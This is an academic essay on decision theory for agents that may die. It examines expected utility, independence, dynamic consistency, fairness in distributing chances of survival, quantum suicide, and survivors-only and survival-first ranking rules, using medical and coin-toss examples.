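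Sarin and Wakker defend swapping by arguing that whoever draws the tree chooses the order of the events arbitrarily. This is convincing for facts that are already settled, like the state of the patient's heart, but less so for two dangers that somebody has to live through. They accept that order could affect people's evaluations in experiments. Their proof also requires that the outcome can vary in all four cases. If the first event kills the patient, the second makes no difference to her, so the proof can't use that branch.

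An opponent of expected utility can follow Ana and give up only the forward-looking condition. According to Sarin and Wakker, Machina and McClennen (1990, *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*) both do this. But folding back then no longer works, because the value of one branch depends on what was possible on the others.

### What expected utility implies for a mortal agent

Applied to a prospect (p, F), these results give the formula from the first section:

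V(p, F) = p · E[u | survival] + (1 − p) · u(d).

From here on, m stands for the average utility given survival, and no longer for the modest outcome in the hazard tree. Subtracting the constant u(d) leaves the ranking unchanged and gives

V(p, F) − u(d) = p · [m − u(d)].

The agent multiplies its chance of survival by the amount by which life is, on average, better than death. In the emphysema example, with "improved" at 1 and "not improved" at 0, the operation is better than medical therapy if

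0.921 × [0.28 − u(d)] > 0.987 × [0.04 − u(d)],

which holds when u(d) is above about −3.3. As in the hazard tree, an earlier risk of death common to both options cancels out and leaves the threshold unchanged.

The formula also implies separability given survival. The prospect (p, F) is a mixture of (1, F) and certain death in proportions p and 1 − p. Independence, with certain death as the third prospect, therefore implies that (p, F) is at least as good as (p, G) exactly when (1, F) is at least as good as (1, G).

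Separability is much weaker than independence because it applies only to comparisons between prospects with equal chances of survival. An agent that scored prospects by p + m, the chance of survival plus the average utility, would satisfy separability but not independence. If the average utilities of F and G are 0.2 and 0.6, this agent prefers (1, F), which scores 1.2, to (0.5, G), which scores 1.1. But if an earlier hazard halves both chances of survival, the scores become 0.7 and 0.85 and the ranking reverses.

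### Ignoring only the hazards of death

Suppose the three conditions apply only to hazards that either kill the agent or leave its options unchanged. The agent then ignores a risk of death that it has survived, but other kinds of past luck may still affect its choices. Multiplying two prospects' chances of survival by the same positive factor therefore never changes which one the agent ranks higher.

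Assume also that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, that the agent uses m to rank prospects in which survival is certain, and that it prefers every possible life to death. These assumptions determine most of the ranking.

First, a higher chance of survival with the same F must be better. Suppose instead that (a, F) were at least as good as (1, F) for some a below 1. Multiplying both chances by a shows that (a², F) is at least as good as (a, F), and by repeating this we find that (aⁿ, F) is at least as good as (1, F) for every n. Since aⁿ approaches zero as n grows, continuity implies that certain death would be at least as good as (1, F), which contradicts the preference for life.

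Second, only p and m matter. If F and G have the same average utility, the agent is indifferent between (1, F) and (1, G). Multiplying by p makes it indifferent between (p, F) and (p, G).

Third, assume that life has a best outcome, b. By continuity, there is some probability h(m) at which the agent is indifferent between surviving for certain with average utility m and a gamble that gives b with probability h(m) and otherwise kills the agent. This is the probability measured in the standard gamble. It is positive, because life is better than death, and it rises with m.

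Now multiply both sides of this indifference by p. The agent is indifferent between (p, F) and a chance p · h(m) of getting b, with death otherwise. It prefers a higher chance of b, so

(p, F) is at least as good as (q, G) if and only if p · h(m_F) ≥ q · h(m_G),

where m_F and m_G are the average utilities under F and G.

Any continuous, positive and increasing h satisfies the assumptions, even if it is curved. For example, let h(m) = m², with every life scored between 0 and 1, excluding 0. Certain survival with m = 0.42 scores about 0.176, while a one-in-four chance of survival with m = 0.8 scores 0.16, so the agent prefers the safe prospect. Now suppose a fair coin is tossed first. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between the two prospects, and if it lands tails, the agent must take the risky one.

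Before the toss, the plan to take the safe prospect on heads has a survival probability of 0.625 and an average utility of 0.496, so it scores about 0.154. The plan to take the risky prospect whatever happens scores 0.16. The agent therefore plans to take the risky prospect but switches to the safe one if the coin lands heads. A fatal hazard could never cause this change, but the coin does because tails leaves the agent alive with a different chance of survival.

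Full independence removes this inconsistency by making h a straight line. Let a coin with probability a of heads give a sure survival with average utility m₁ on heads and m₂ on tails. Survival is certain, so the average utility of the whole is am₁ + (1 − a)m₂. Independence lets us replace each side of the coin with the equally good gamble between b and death, so

h(am₁ + (1 − a)m₂) = a · h(m₁) + (1 − a) · h(m₂).

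Only a straight line satisfies this for every a, m₁ and m₂. So h(m) = k(m − c), where k is positive and c is the utility of a life exactly as good as death, which is u(d). Since k doesn't affect the ranking, we can set it to 1, which gives h(m) = m − u(d). Whether this agent ignores survived hazards or maximises expected utility depends only on the shape of h.

### Maximising the chance of survival

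Karni and Schmeidler (1986), in *Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk*, assumed instead that an individual maximises the probability of being alive at the end of a period, according to Acharya and Balvers (2001) in *Optimal Lifetime Utility When Time Preference Depends on Survival Probabilities*.

Suppose that a lottery gives amounts of food x with probabilities π(x), and that someone who gets x survives with probability s(x). The total probability of survival is

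S = Σ π(x) · s(x).

This has the form of expected utility, with s as the utility function. If we mix two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion, the third adds the same amount to both totals and cancels, so the ranking satisfies independence. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.5 with no meals, 0.9 with one and 0.95 with two. One meal for certain gives a 0.9 chance of survival, while a coin toss between none and two gives 0.725, so the individual avoids the gamble without disliking risk as such.

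This shows how a survival-maximiser would value food or shelter. It doesn't help the emphysema patient, because someone whose only aim is to survive ignores how good life is in F. For them, even a tiny gain in p would outweigh any loss in health that didn't threaten survival.

Acharya and Balvers use a similar objective, expected length of life, which is also linear in probabilities. They acknowledge that this objective already builds in the assumptions needed for expected utility, including independence. The argument therefore still has to explain why an agent would have such an objective. They suggest that evolution could explain it, because paying attention to alternatives that didn't happen has no survival value.

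Okasha (2011) argues in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* that evolution is more closely connected to theories that reject independence. In his example, an animal can forage safely for 5 units of food, or take a risk that brings either 9 units or 1 with equal probability. Both strategies average 5 units, but natural selection may favour the safe one.

One possible reason is that extra food brings fewer and fewer extra offspring, which expected utility can accommodate. Another is that all the animals that take the risk may have the same luck. If each unit of food produces one offspring, then after one good year and one bad year the risky type has multiplied by 9 × 1 = 9 and the safe type by 5 × 5 = 25. This fits Arthur Robson's finding, reported by Acharya and Balvers, that maximising expected offspring is the right criterion when each individual's risk is its own, but may not be when a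 shock hits a whole type at once. This weakens the evolutionary case for a survival-maximiser, though such an agent would still obey independence.

### Avoiding regrettable consequences

Hammond's 2022 paper restates his theorem in terms of regret. For each event, a "base relation" indicates which of two consequences is regrettable, if either is. A family of these relations is "prerational" if some rule of behaviour covering all finite trees leads at every node to exactly the available consequences that are not regrettable. Hammond proves that a family is prerational if and only if every relation in it is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, and the family also satisfies a version of the sure-thing principle.

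Plans matter little in this version. Hammond says that planned behaviour is typically inconsistent, but that this doesn't matter, because only the move an agent makes on reaching a node affects what happens. Ben still fails the test, because he predictably ends up with a prospect he ranks below another he could have had.

Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a more permissive standard, under which behaviour is irrational only if the agent would want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. Someone who understood independence and still violated it without embarrassment could then count as rational. Hammond prefers to look for regret about consequences, and borrows an example from Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems small. He then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio.

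The example is a good answer to Ben but a weaker one to Ana, who carries out her plan and is content with it. Her choice is regrettable only if we judge it by what she would have preferred without the hazard. Prerationality includes this standard, since what counts as regrettable at a node depends only on what is still available there.

The 2022 version also allows the available consequences to differ between states of the world. The standard theory assumes that they are the same in every state, which Hammond considers especially unrealistic for accidents that may be fatal. *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* (Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2022) describes a related example that Robert Aumann sent to Savage. A man's wife needs a dangerous operation, and he thinks she has an even chance of surviving it. He may prefer a bet that pays $100 if she survives to one that pays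 $100 if a coin lands heads, because the money would be worth little to him without her. An observer who inferred his beliefs from his bets would wrongly conclude that he thought her survival more likely than not.

In Hammond's approach, "$100 with her alive" and "$100 after her death" can be different consequences, each available only in some states. A single ranking has to cover the consequences from every state. If the preferences are also continuous, and every state has at least three consequences that the agent ranks differently, prerationality is equivalent to maximising expected utility with a positive probability for every state.

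An agent who may die can fail to meet the requirement of three consequences. In a state where it will die whatever it does, the only consequence is d. All its options are then identical in that state, so we can't infer from its choices how likely it thinks the state is. Different bequests could supply the missing consequences. The prospect (p, F) also avoids the problem, by taking the probability of survival as given. A state such as "the patient has a weak heart" can meet the requirement if surgery would kill her and drugs would not, provided that life with the drugs could go better or worse.

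### Acting against one's own preferences

In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) tries to show that people who violate independence can be forced to act against their own preferences. Ben's position in the hazard tree is an example.

Gustafsson's first principle is that a rational person never follows a plan if, now or at any node they could reach, they prefer the prospect of another plan available to them there. Ben has only two plans, and both violate this principle. The plan to take the safe option violates it before the hazard, because he then prefers the prospect of the risky plan. The plan to take the risky option violates it after the hazard, because he then prefers the safe one. The second principle is that rational preferences never force anyone to violate a requirement of rationality, so Ben's preferences are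 irrational.

One objection is that nobody chooses anything at the start of the hazard tree, since the first node is a chance node. Gustafsson replies that a plan is about future choices, and that we could add an earlier choice anyway. Suppose Ben can pay a fee in advance to commit himself to the risky option, and the fee lowers the utility of the good outcome from 1 to 0.95. He foresees that without the commitment he will take the safe option after the hazard, and he scores that plan at 0.56. He scores the commitment at 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, so he pays. He could have declined the offer and then taken the risky option, with the same chance of survival and no fee.

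This argument establishes only a weak version of independence: if X is better than Y, then mixing each with the same third prospect can't make Y's mixture better than X's. The mixtures may still be equally good. To show that this is too weak for expected utility, Gustafsson constructs a deliberately implausible theory with good, neutral and "cancelling" outcomes. A prospect's score is its probability of a good outcome minus its probability of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. A good outcome is better than a neutral one, but if we mix each 50–50 with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures score zero.

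He closes this gap by making the better prospect slightly worse. If X is better than Y, then a slightly worse version, X⁻, should still be better than Y. If the mixture containing X and the mixture containing Y are equally good, the mixture containing X⁻ must be worse than the one containing Y. X⁻ and Y then have the pattern that traps Ben. This step assumes transitivity and a dominance principle: one prospect is better than another if their outcomes can be paired so that the outcomes in each pair are equally probable, and the first prospect's outcome is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. It also assumes completeness, and Gustafsson doubts that arguments of this kind can establish it.

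A different tree deals with the preferences that Maurice Allais used against independence. His gambles had prizes of $1 million, $5 million and nothing. Replacing these with the modest outcome, the good outcome and death gives:

| Option | Good | Modest | Death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

When the outcomes are sums of money, many people prefer option 1 to option 2 and option 4 to option 3. Here, options 1 and 2 share an 89 per cent chance of the modest outcome, and options 3 and 4 share an 89 per cent chance of death. If independence holds, these shared parts can't affect the rankings, so the two preferences conflict.

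In Gustafsson's tree, someone makes options 1 and 4 slightly worse, and then a fair coin decides which pair the person chooses from. She still takes 1 on heads and 4 on tails. Without the worsening, this plan would give her a 5 per cent chance of the good outcome, a 50 per cent chance of the modest one and a 45 per cent chance of death. Taking 2 on heads and 3 on tails gives the same chances without the worsening. By following her preferences, she therefore carries out a plan that is worse, outcome for outcome, than another she could have followed.

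Gustafsson makes every outcome in options 1 and 4 worse. We can't do that here if death is a single outcome and nothing is worse than it. We can repair the argument by worsening only the outcomes other than death and using the dominance principle above, which is a little stronger than the one he needs in this tree. This shouldn't be controversial, because he points out that Lara Buchak, who defends preferences like Allais's, accepts an even stronger principle.

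In both trees, we assume that the person ranks the options at a later node as she would if she faced them on their own. Ana doesn't rank them this way, so she never acts against a preference she has at the time. To show that she is irrational, we would need to argue separately that a danger she has already escaped can't be a reason for her choice.

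## Agents who care how a risk of death arises

After the hazard, Ana takes a risk that she would have refused if there had been no hazard. To defend her, we have to explain why a danger that is already over should still affect her choice. Machina's story about a mother is meant to explain this.

### A treat and a dose

A mother has one treat, which she can't divide, and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. This violates independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as each. She tosses the coin and her son loses. He asks for another toss, since she said she preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

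A forward-looking mother couldn't refuse to toss again. After the toss she can hand over the treat or toss again, the same options she had at the start. She preferred to toss then, so she must prefer it now, and she will keep tossing forever.

Suppose a doctor tosses a coin to decide which of two patients gets the only dose of a drug that both need to survive. Before the toss, each patient has the prospect (1/2, F). Afterwards, one has (1, F) and the other faces certain death. A forward-looking doctor with the mother's preferences would then prefer to toss again, and would keep tossing until both patients died.

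Bradley and Stefánsson explain why the doctor should stop after the first toss. If she tosses again because it favoured one patient, that patient's overall chance of getting the dose falls to a quarter and the other's rises to three-quarters. In their view, a fair chance benefits even the patient who loses, but only if the doctor acts on the result, so tossing again would destroy that benefit. They also accept another explanation, that the winner now owns the dose.

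Such a doctor sometimes avoids free information. If somebody tosses the coin before she has decided which patient to assign to heads, she doesn't want to see how it landed, because assigning heads after seeing the result would just be picking a patient. Bradley and Stefánsson don't think this is irrational, since seeing the coin would defeat the purpose of tossing it.

### At the node after the hazard

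Machina's agent treats risks in the same way. Suppose it reached a choice node with probability a, and would otherwise have got Z. At that node, it ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

aX + (1 − a)Z is at least as good as aY + (1 − a)Z.

After surviving the hazard, Ana still compares the two plans as they stood at the start, so she doesn't change her mind and nobody can charge her to switch plans.

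McClennen's "resolute" agent behaves the same way for a different reason. It adopts a plan at the start and later treats that plan as a reason to act, even if it would choose differently when facing the remaining options on their own. A resolute Ben would take the risky option after the hazard. The drawback is that he must turn down an option he would prefer if he considered only what can still happen.

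Ana also has to decide when her decision tree began. Her bonus of 0.1 applies only to plans that make survival certain from the start. Even an earlier one-in-a-million risk of death removes the bonus from the safe option, and the risky option then has the higher value, roughly 0.75 against 0.7. If the tree begins at birth, Ana never gets the bonus, because everybody has survived much larger risks than that, and she behaves like an ordinary expected utility maximiser. If it begins this morning, her decision about an operation may depend on whether she crossed a road on her way to the hospital. I think this is the most serious practical problem for her position.

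Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, offers a way to defend Ben without making him resolute. He considers an agent who first chooses between A and B. A leads to a choice between 1 and 2, and B leads to a choice between 3 and 4. In Hammond's argument, this is equivalent to one choice among the four endings. Levi objects that at the first stage the agent can choose only A or B, and must predict what it will do later. An agent can therefore value its acts by their consequences and still choose differently in the decision tree than it would from a list of plans.

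On this view, (0.6, g) isn't available to Ben in the hazard tree, because he would not carry out the plan that leads to it. He therefore makes no mistake when he takes the safe option after the hazard, since he gives up nothing he could have had. But he is still willing to pay for a commitment to the risky option, as in Gustafsson's argument, so he ends up worse off than someone who could simply have kept to the plan.

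Carla gives up the outcome-only condition and takes the safe option after the hazard, as she planned. She will pay to change the timing of a risk. Suppose she can choose between the upfront tree and a version of the hazard tree with a fee that lowers the utility of every outcome in which she lives by 0.04. Her best option in the upfront tree is worth 0.6. In the hazard tree, the safe option is worth 0.66 + 0.1 = 0.76 to a survivor, or 0.608 at the start, so she chooses the hazard tree and pays the fee. This gives her a 0.8 chance of a slightly worsened m, although the upfront tree offered the same chance of m without the fee. Unless the wait is part of the outcomes, she seems to gain nothing by paying.

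### Dangers that can no longer kill

The usual objection to Ana is that she acts on something that can no longer affect her. The 0.2 chance of death has passed, and neither (0.8, m) nor (0.6, g) is still available to her.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) answers by distinguishing two possible standards for an agent's choices. On the first, choices should serve the agent's preferences over the prospects still open to it. Ben then does nothing wrong when he abandons the risky plan, since his earlier ranking is no longer relevant. On the second, choices should serve the agent's present preferences over prospects as they stood at the start, including risks that are now over. Ana then does nothing wrong either. Hammond's argument works against every agent that violates independence only if both standards apply at once. If both do matter, an agent whose preferences conflict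 has a reason to look for a compromise, but this doesn't show that it should change its preferences to remove the conflict.

A defender of expected utility could say that only outcomes matter as ends and an agent's attitudes to prospects are just means to them. The paper finds this standard more promising because the other two can't support monotonicity, the principle that an agent shouldn't choose one option if another would be preferable however the uncertainty turned out. Under those two, someone with a strong enough desire for certainty could violate monotonicity and still serve their ends. But even if only outcomes matter, an agent can avoid paying for commitments by keeping to its plans, so it doesn't need to adopt independence.

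This is a good answer to the claim that Ana is inconsistent, but it gives her no reason to count a past danger. The paper itself describes the standard that supports her as intuitively implausible. The doctor has a better reason to consider the past, because another patient has a claim on the result of the toss. Nobody gains anything lasting from the danger Ana survived. Machina's example of the mother therefore supports the doctor much more strongly than it supports Ana.

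### A test that changes what the patient knows

The outcome-only condition is easier to doubt when a patient doesn't know the probabilities. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle about drawing balls from an urn, which we can turn into a medical case. Of 90 patients, 30 have disease R and the other 60 have disease B or G, in unknown proportions. A patient from this group doesn't know which disease she has, and a treatment saves her only if it works on that disease.

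| Treatment | Works on | Chance of survival | Chance of survival after a test rules out G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | R | 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 to 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 |
| 3 | B and G | 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 |
| 4 | R and G | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |

Many people prefer known chances, so they would choose treatment 1 over 2 and treatment 3 over 4. Suppose a test for G comes back negative before the patient chooses. Treatments 1 and 4 are then equivalent, and so are 2 and 3. A forward-looking patient can't prefer both 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. If she planned as though there were no test, she will abandon one of her plans.

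Keeping to the plan isn't attractive here. Before the test, treatment 1 gave her a known chance of one third, but afterwards its chance is as uncertain as treatment 2's. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore reject the outcome-only condition for this case, following Hill (2020). A patient who knows she will get the test result before choosing isn't in the same position as one who must choose without it, even if their plans lead to the same outcome whichever disease they have. Hill argues that the standard definition of dynamic consistency is mistaken, and that a better one removes the conflict with preferences of this kind.

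This defence depends on the proportions being unknown, so it doesn't help Carla, who knows every probability in the hazard tree and learns nothing about them by surviving.

### Two people with different chances of survival

So far the chance of survival has mattered because of what it may lead to, but it could also matter in itself. Stefánsson, in *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, considers Ahmed, whose risk of dying in the next year is p₁ = 0.5, and Bogart, whose risk is p₂ = 1/3. They are alike in every other morally relevant respect. Somebody can lower either risk by ten percentage points, but not both.

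Stefánsson would help Ahmed. The expected number of deaths is the same either way, but Bogart is already more likely to live, so his claim is weaker. In general, Stefánsson's principle favours the person with the lower chance of survival, provided that help would raise either person's chance by the same amount and wouldn't give the worse-off person the higher chance.

One simple rule that satisfies this principle adds the square roots of the two men's chances of survival. To compare it with an evaluation by final outcomes, suppose that the danger can kill either man but never both, so the death toll is either zero or one. Suppose also that Ahmed can get a weaker treatment, which lowers his risk by 9.5 percentage points instead of ten.

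| Option | Ahmed's risk | Bogart's risk | Chance that one of them dies | Sum of the square roots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help Ahmed | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.733 | 1.591 |
| Help Bogart | 0.500 | 0.233 | 0.733 | 1.583 |
| Help Ahmed with the weaker treatment | 0.405 | 0.333 | 0.738 | 1.588 |

An impartial planner who looks only at final outcomes is indifferent between the first two options and prefers helping Bogart to giving Ahmed the weaker treatment. The square-root rule ranks both ways of helping Ahmed above helping Bogart. Giving Ahmed the weaker treatment instead of helping Bogart would lead to about five more deaths in every 1,000 such pairs, which a planner using the rule would accept to make their chances more equal.

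The assumption that Ahmed and Bogart can't both die matters, because if their risks were independent, the chance of both dying would be 13.3 per cent after helping Ahmed and 11.7 per cent after helping Bogart. A planner who looked only at outcomes could reasonably care about that difference.

The two ways of evaluating can differ by much more. In another of Stefánsson's examples, a planner can either rescue a trapped miner, who will then have a 0.98 chance of survival, or introduce safety measures that raise the survival chance of each of 100 other miners from 0.98 to 0.9898. Either option saves 0.98 lives on average. Under the square-root rule, the rescue adds about 0.99 to the total and the safety measures add only 0.49. Stefánsson's principle favours the rescue only with a further assumption about adding up small benefits, which the square-root rule doesn't need because it already adds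 them up.

For a single person, taking the square root need not change how past dangers count. If death has utility zero and a prospect is scored by √p · m, where m is the average utility given survival, the ranking is the same as under p · m², the curved rule in the previous section. The person therefore still ignores any fatal hazard they have survived. The new element here is the comparison between people.

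### Worse whichever way the coin lands

Giving weight to chances can violate monotonicity, which Stefánsson calls State Dominance. He replaces the dose with a kidney that could save either Annabelle or Beatrice. Suppose tossing a coin for it takes time, and the delay cuts the winner's chance of survival to 0.98. Whichever way the coin lands, a surgeon who doesn't mind which patient lives will find the result slightly worse than giving Annabelle the kidney at once. But the toss gives each patient a 0.49 chance of survival. The square roots of these chances add up to 1.4, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to Annabelle, so the square-root rule ranks the toss higher.

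Stefánsson accepts this and argues that a planner has another reason to reject monotonicity. Ann likes taking risks with her own well-being and Bell dislikes them. One of them will get a well-being level of 50 for certain, and the other will get 30 or 70, depending on a coin toss. However the coin lands, giving the gamble to Bell instead of Ann only swaps who gets which level. An impartial planner who accepts monotonicity must therefore be indifferent between the two options, even though both women want Ann to have the gamble.

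The argument depends on a scale of well-being that doesn't come from choices between lotteries. If we measured Ann's utilities in the usual way, from her gambles, then 50 for certain would be as good for her as an even chance of 30 or 70. Stefánsson acknowledges this and suggests measuring well-being from comparisons that involve no risk. Readers who doubt that anyone can do this will find the case for monotonicity much stronger. Even if he is right about Ann and Bell, it doesn't follow that a surgeon should accept a worse result for certain to make the chances more equal.

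### Values that depend on what might have happened

Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, build concern for chances into a formal theory by dropping consequentialism, which they define as the assumption that welfare in a state of the world depends only on what happens in that state. They describe a person's situation as (uᵢ, z, σ), where σ is the state that occurs, uᵢ lists the person's utility in every state, including those that didn't occur, and z is the information about probabilities. Two people who die in the same state can therefore be in different situations if only one of them had a chance of living.

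They replace the old assumption with three rankings, which compare individual situations, whole societies after the uncertainty is resolved, and prospects beforehand. Several axioms connect these rankings. If everyone's situation is at least as good in one society as in another, the first society is at least as good as the second. If one prospect leads to a society at least as good as another prospect does in every state, the first prospect is at least as good as the second. This second axiom is monotonicity again, but it is much less demanding now that the value of each state can include what might have happened in the others. They also require that people who face no risk, and whom the choice doesn't affect, make no difference to the ranking. Otherwise a planner might need to know how well people in the distant past had lived.

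In one of their examples, if all states are equally likely, the value of a person's situation depends on

λ · (utility in the state that occurs) + (1 − λ) · (expected utility),

where λ is between 0 and 1. Give life utility 1 and death utility 0, and let λ be 1/2. A patient who loses a fair toss for the dose scores 0.25, and one who never had a chance scores 0. The winner of the toss scores 0.75, which is less than the 1 scored by a patient who was always going to get the dose. That is a little strange, since both are alive and well.

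The axioms allow two families of rules. One adds up a value for every person in every state. Suppose that a planner uses such a rule with the same value function for everyone, and also wants to respect people's own expected utilities whenever everybody shares the same fate. The rule then reduces to

G(expected utility of person 1) + G(expected utility of person 2) + …,

for some increasing function G. If G is the square root and the only outcomes are life and death, this is the rule used above for Ahmed and Bogart. It takes no account of how equal people turn out to be in the end.

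The other family uses exponentials and can respond to both chances and final outcomes. In one version, the planner adds 1 to each person's score, takes the geometric mean across people in each state, and averages the results across states. The table applies both rules to two patients, with λ = 1/2. In the last row, a coin flip determines whether both patients live or both die.

| Option | Expected survivors | Sum of the square roots | Exponential rule |
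| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor picks who lives | 1 | 1.000 | 1.414 |
| A coin decides who lives | 1 | 1.414 | 1.479 |
| A coin decides whether both live | 1 | 1.414 | 1.500 |

Only the exponential rule distinguishes all three options. But it violates a stronger axiom about unaffected people, which applies when those at risk all share the same fate. If one patient faces a risk, adding another who is certain to live can change whether the planner wants the first to take it. The rule is also undefined if some lives are too far below death on the utility scale, because it would then need the logarithm of a negative number. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe their results as largely negative, since none of the rules gives planners everything they might want.

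### Writing fairness into the outcomes

The philosopher John Broome would keep monotonicity and describe the outcomes in more detail, as in the earlier example of the two hospitals. A surgeon who prefers the toss then does not violate monotonicity. Since added detail could excuse any preference, Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them.

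Stefánsson agrees that unfairness concerns what might have happened, but he treats it as a relation between outcomes instead of a property of a single outcome. He regards this as a modelling choice that no argument can settle. For questions about how planners should treat risks to life, he prefers to keep the risks separate from the goods people end up with, so that a description of the options doesn't already contain the planner's attitude to them.

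I think the two approaches are closer than this suggests. We can read the scores of Fleurbaey and colleagues as values of Broome's richer outcomes, with 0.25 for "died after a fair toss" and 0 for "died without ever having had a chance". But redescribing the outcomes doesn't supply these numbers, and Fleurbaey and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier theories of this kind. The numbers also depend on the chances, so a patient who dies after losing a draw that gave him a one-in-ten chance of living scores 0.05 on the same formula. A planner who writes fairness into the outcomes therefore needs a different death outcome for each chance of avoiding death, but the pair (p, F) has only one death outcome.

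## Rules that ignore the chance of death or put survival first

Maximising expected utility requires assigning a utility to death, but two simpler rules do not. The survivors-only rule ranks prospects by m, the average utility given survival, and ignores p. The survival-first rule ranks prospects by p and uses m only to break ties.

### Counting only the survivors

Suppose A is certain survival with utility 5, B is survival with probability 0.1 and utility 10, and C is certain survival with utility 0. An agent that uses the survivors-only rule prefers B to A, because 10 is more than 5. Now use a fair coin to mix each of them with C:

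| Prospect | Chance of survival | Average utility of survivors | Chance of survival after mixing with C | Average utility after mixing with C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

B leaves so few survivors that ten out of every eleven in its mixture with C come from C. The agent therefore prefers the mixture containing A, and this preference violates independence.

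In a decision tree, this agent abandons its own plan. Suppose a coin is tossed first, and tails gives C while heads gives a choice between A and B. Before the toss, the agent plans to take A on heads, since 2.5 is more than 0.91. If the coin lands heads, it takes B. Like Ben, it would give up utility in advance to prevent this. A commitment to A that lowers utility by one unit in every outcome still leaves an average of 1.5, which is more than 0.91, so the agent accepts it and ends up with 4 or −1. It could have had 5 or 0 by declining the commitment and then taking A.

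A coin that leaves the agent alive on tails causes this reversal, but an earlier risk of death would not. The same holds for the curved rule h(m) = m² in an earlier section.

The survivors-only rule is an extreme case of weighted utility, a generalisation of expected utility in which some outcomes count for more than their probabilities. If outcome x has probability π(x), weight w(x) and utility u(x), the value of a lottery is

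Σ π(x)w(x)u(x) / Σ π(x)w(x).

Give every outcome in life weight 1 and death weight w. The value of a prospect is then

[p · m + (1 − p) · w · u(d)] / [p + (1 − p) · w].

With w = 1 this is expected utility. With w = 0 the utility of death disappears, p cancels, and only m is left. A small positive weight can also cause a reversal. If u(d) = 0, the agent prefers B to A whenever w is below 1/9, but it prefers the mixture containing A for every w from 0 to 1.

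A weight of zero also violates continuity. The agent prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of a life worth 10 to the certainty of a life worth 5. If it also ranks certain death below every life, then no probability of death below 1 is high enough to make it choose the certain life worth 5.

### Quantum suicide

Hardly anyone would choose an operation this way, but a similar idea has defenders in the philosophy of physics. On Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of the universe. A device could kill someone instantly on one result and do nothing on the other. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* explains Euan Squires's argument that this person should always expect to survive, because one branch contains a living successor and nobody can observe being dead on the other. Max Tegmark accepts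 this conclusion. Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace reject it and hold that the person is in the same position as someone facing an ordinary chance of death.

The case for Squires's view depends on personal identity. After a harmless measurement, someone who sees one result learns something, because they could have found themselves on the other branch. After the deadly measurement, the survivor seems to learn only that they are alive. "I might have been the one who died" makes sense only if some fact beyond the physical and psychological ones settles which branch was mine. Carroll and Wallace want a theory without such extra facts. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* concludes that they must either accept extra facts about identity or value, or concede that the question has no objective answer. The argument covers only cases with no delay between the branching and the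 death. Its example is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physics would expand at the speed of light and kill people before they could see it coming.

A person can reasonably care about a branch in which they are dead, even if nobody experiences being dead, because preferences can be about parts of the world a person will never see. Life insurance serves such preferences. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that a believer in many worlds should care about all her future branches, in proportion to the weights that ordinary quantum mechanics treats as probabilities. She needn't be uncertain about anything, since she knows that every branch will exist. Her evaluation then has the form of expected utility, with p as the total weight of the branches where she lives.

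Being indifferent to what happens after one's death also differs from using the survivors-only rule. Someone who doesn't care what happens on the branches without her gives them all the same utility, u(d), but she still has to compare u(d) with the lives she would otherwise have had there. In the example above, A is worth 5 and B is worth 1 + 0.9u(d), so she should choose B only if u(d) is above about 4.4, which makes death nearly as good as the life that A offers. The survivors-only rule favors B because it raises the weight of the surviving branches from 0.1 to 1.

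The survivors-only rule can favour arranging to die after a bad outcome. Suppose a lottery ticket wins with probability 0.001, and life is worth 10 after winning and 5 after losing. Someone who keeps the ticket has the prospect (1, F), where F has an average of 5.005. Someone who also arranges to die if the ticket loses has the prospect (0.001, G), where G has an average of 10. The rule ranks the second prospect far higher, although the chance of winning is the same and the only change is that death replaces a life worth 5.

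Discarding those branches also gives rare accidents more weight. If the arrangement fails once in every 1,000 losses and leaves an injury with utility −10, about half of the surviving branches contain the injury. Their average utility falls to almost zero, so ordinary life scores higher even under the survivors-only rule.

Greaves treats the requirement that branches count in proportion to their weights as something close to a basic principle of rational action, and she doesn't claim to prove it. A defender of the survivors-only rule can therefore reject it, but then needs a reason why concern for one branch should grow when the person dies on another. Being unable to experience death isn't such a reason. A later section discusses a related question about artificial agents designed to be neutral about when they are shut down.

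### Putting survival first

The survival-first rule avoids these reversals because it satisfies independence. Mix (p, F) and (q, G) with the same third prospect, in proportions a and 1 − a. The two chances of survival now differ by a(p − q), so the safer prospect still gives the safer mixture. If p = q, both mixtures have the same chance of survival, s, and their average utilities differ by

ap(m_F − m_G) / s.

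When two options tie on survival, the agent therefore still prefers the one with the better life. The ranking is also complete and transitive, so a survival-first agent keeps to its plans and never gives anything up to secure a commitment.

A survival-first rule violates continuity, as does the ranking in Hammond's counterexample. An agent who follows it prefers a mediocre life with no risk of death to an excellent life with any risk of death, however small.

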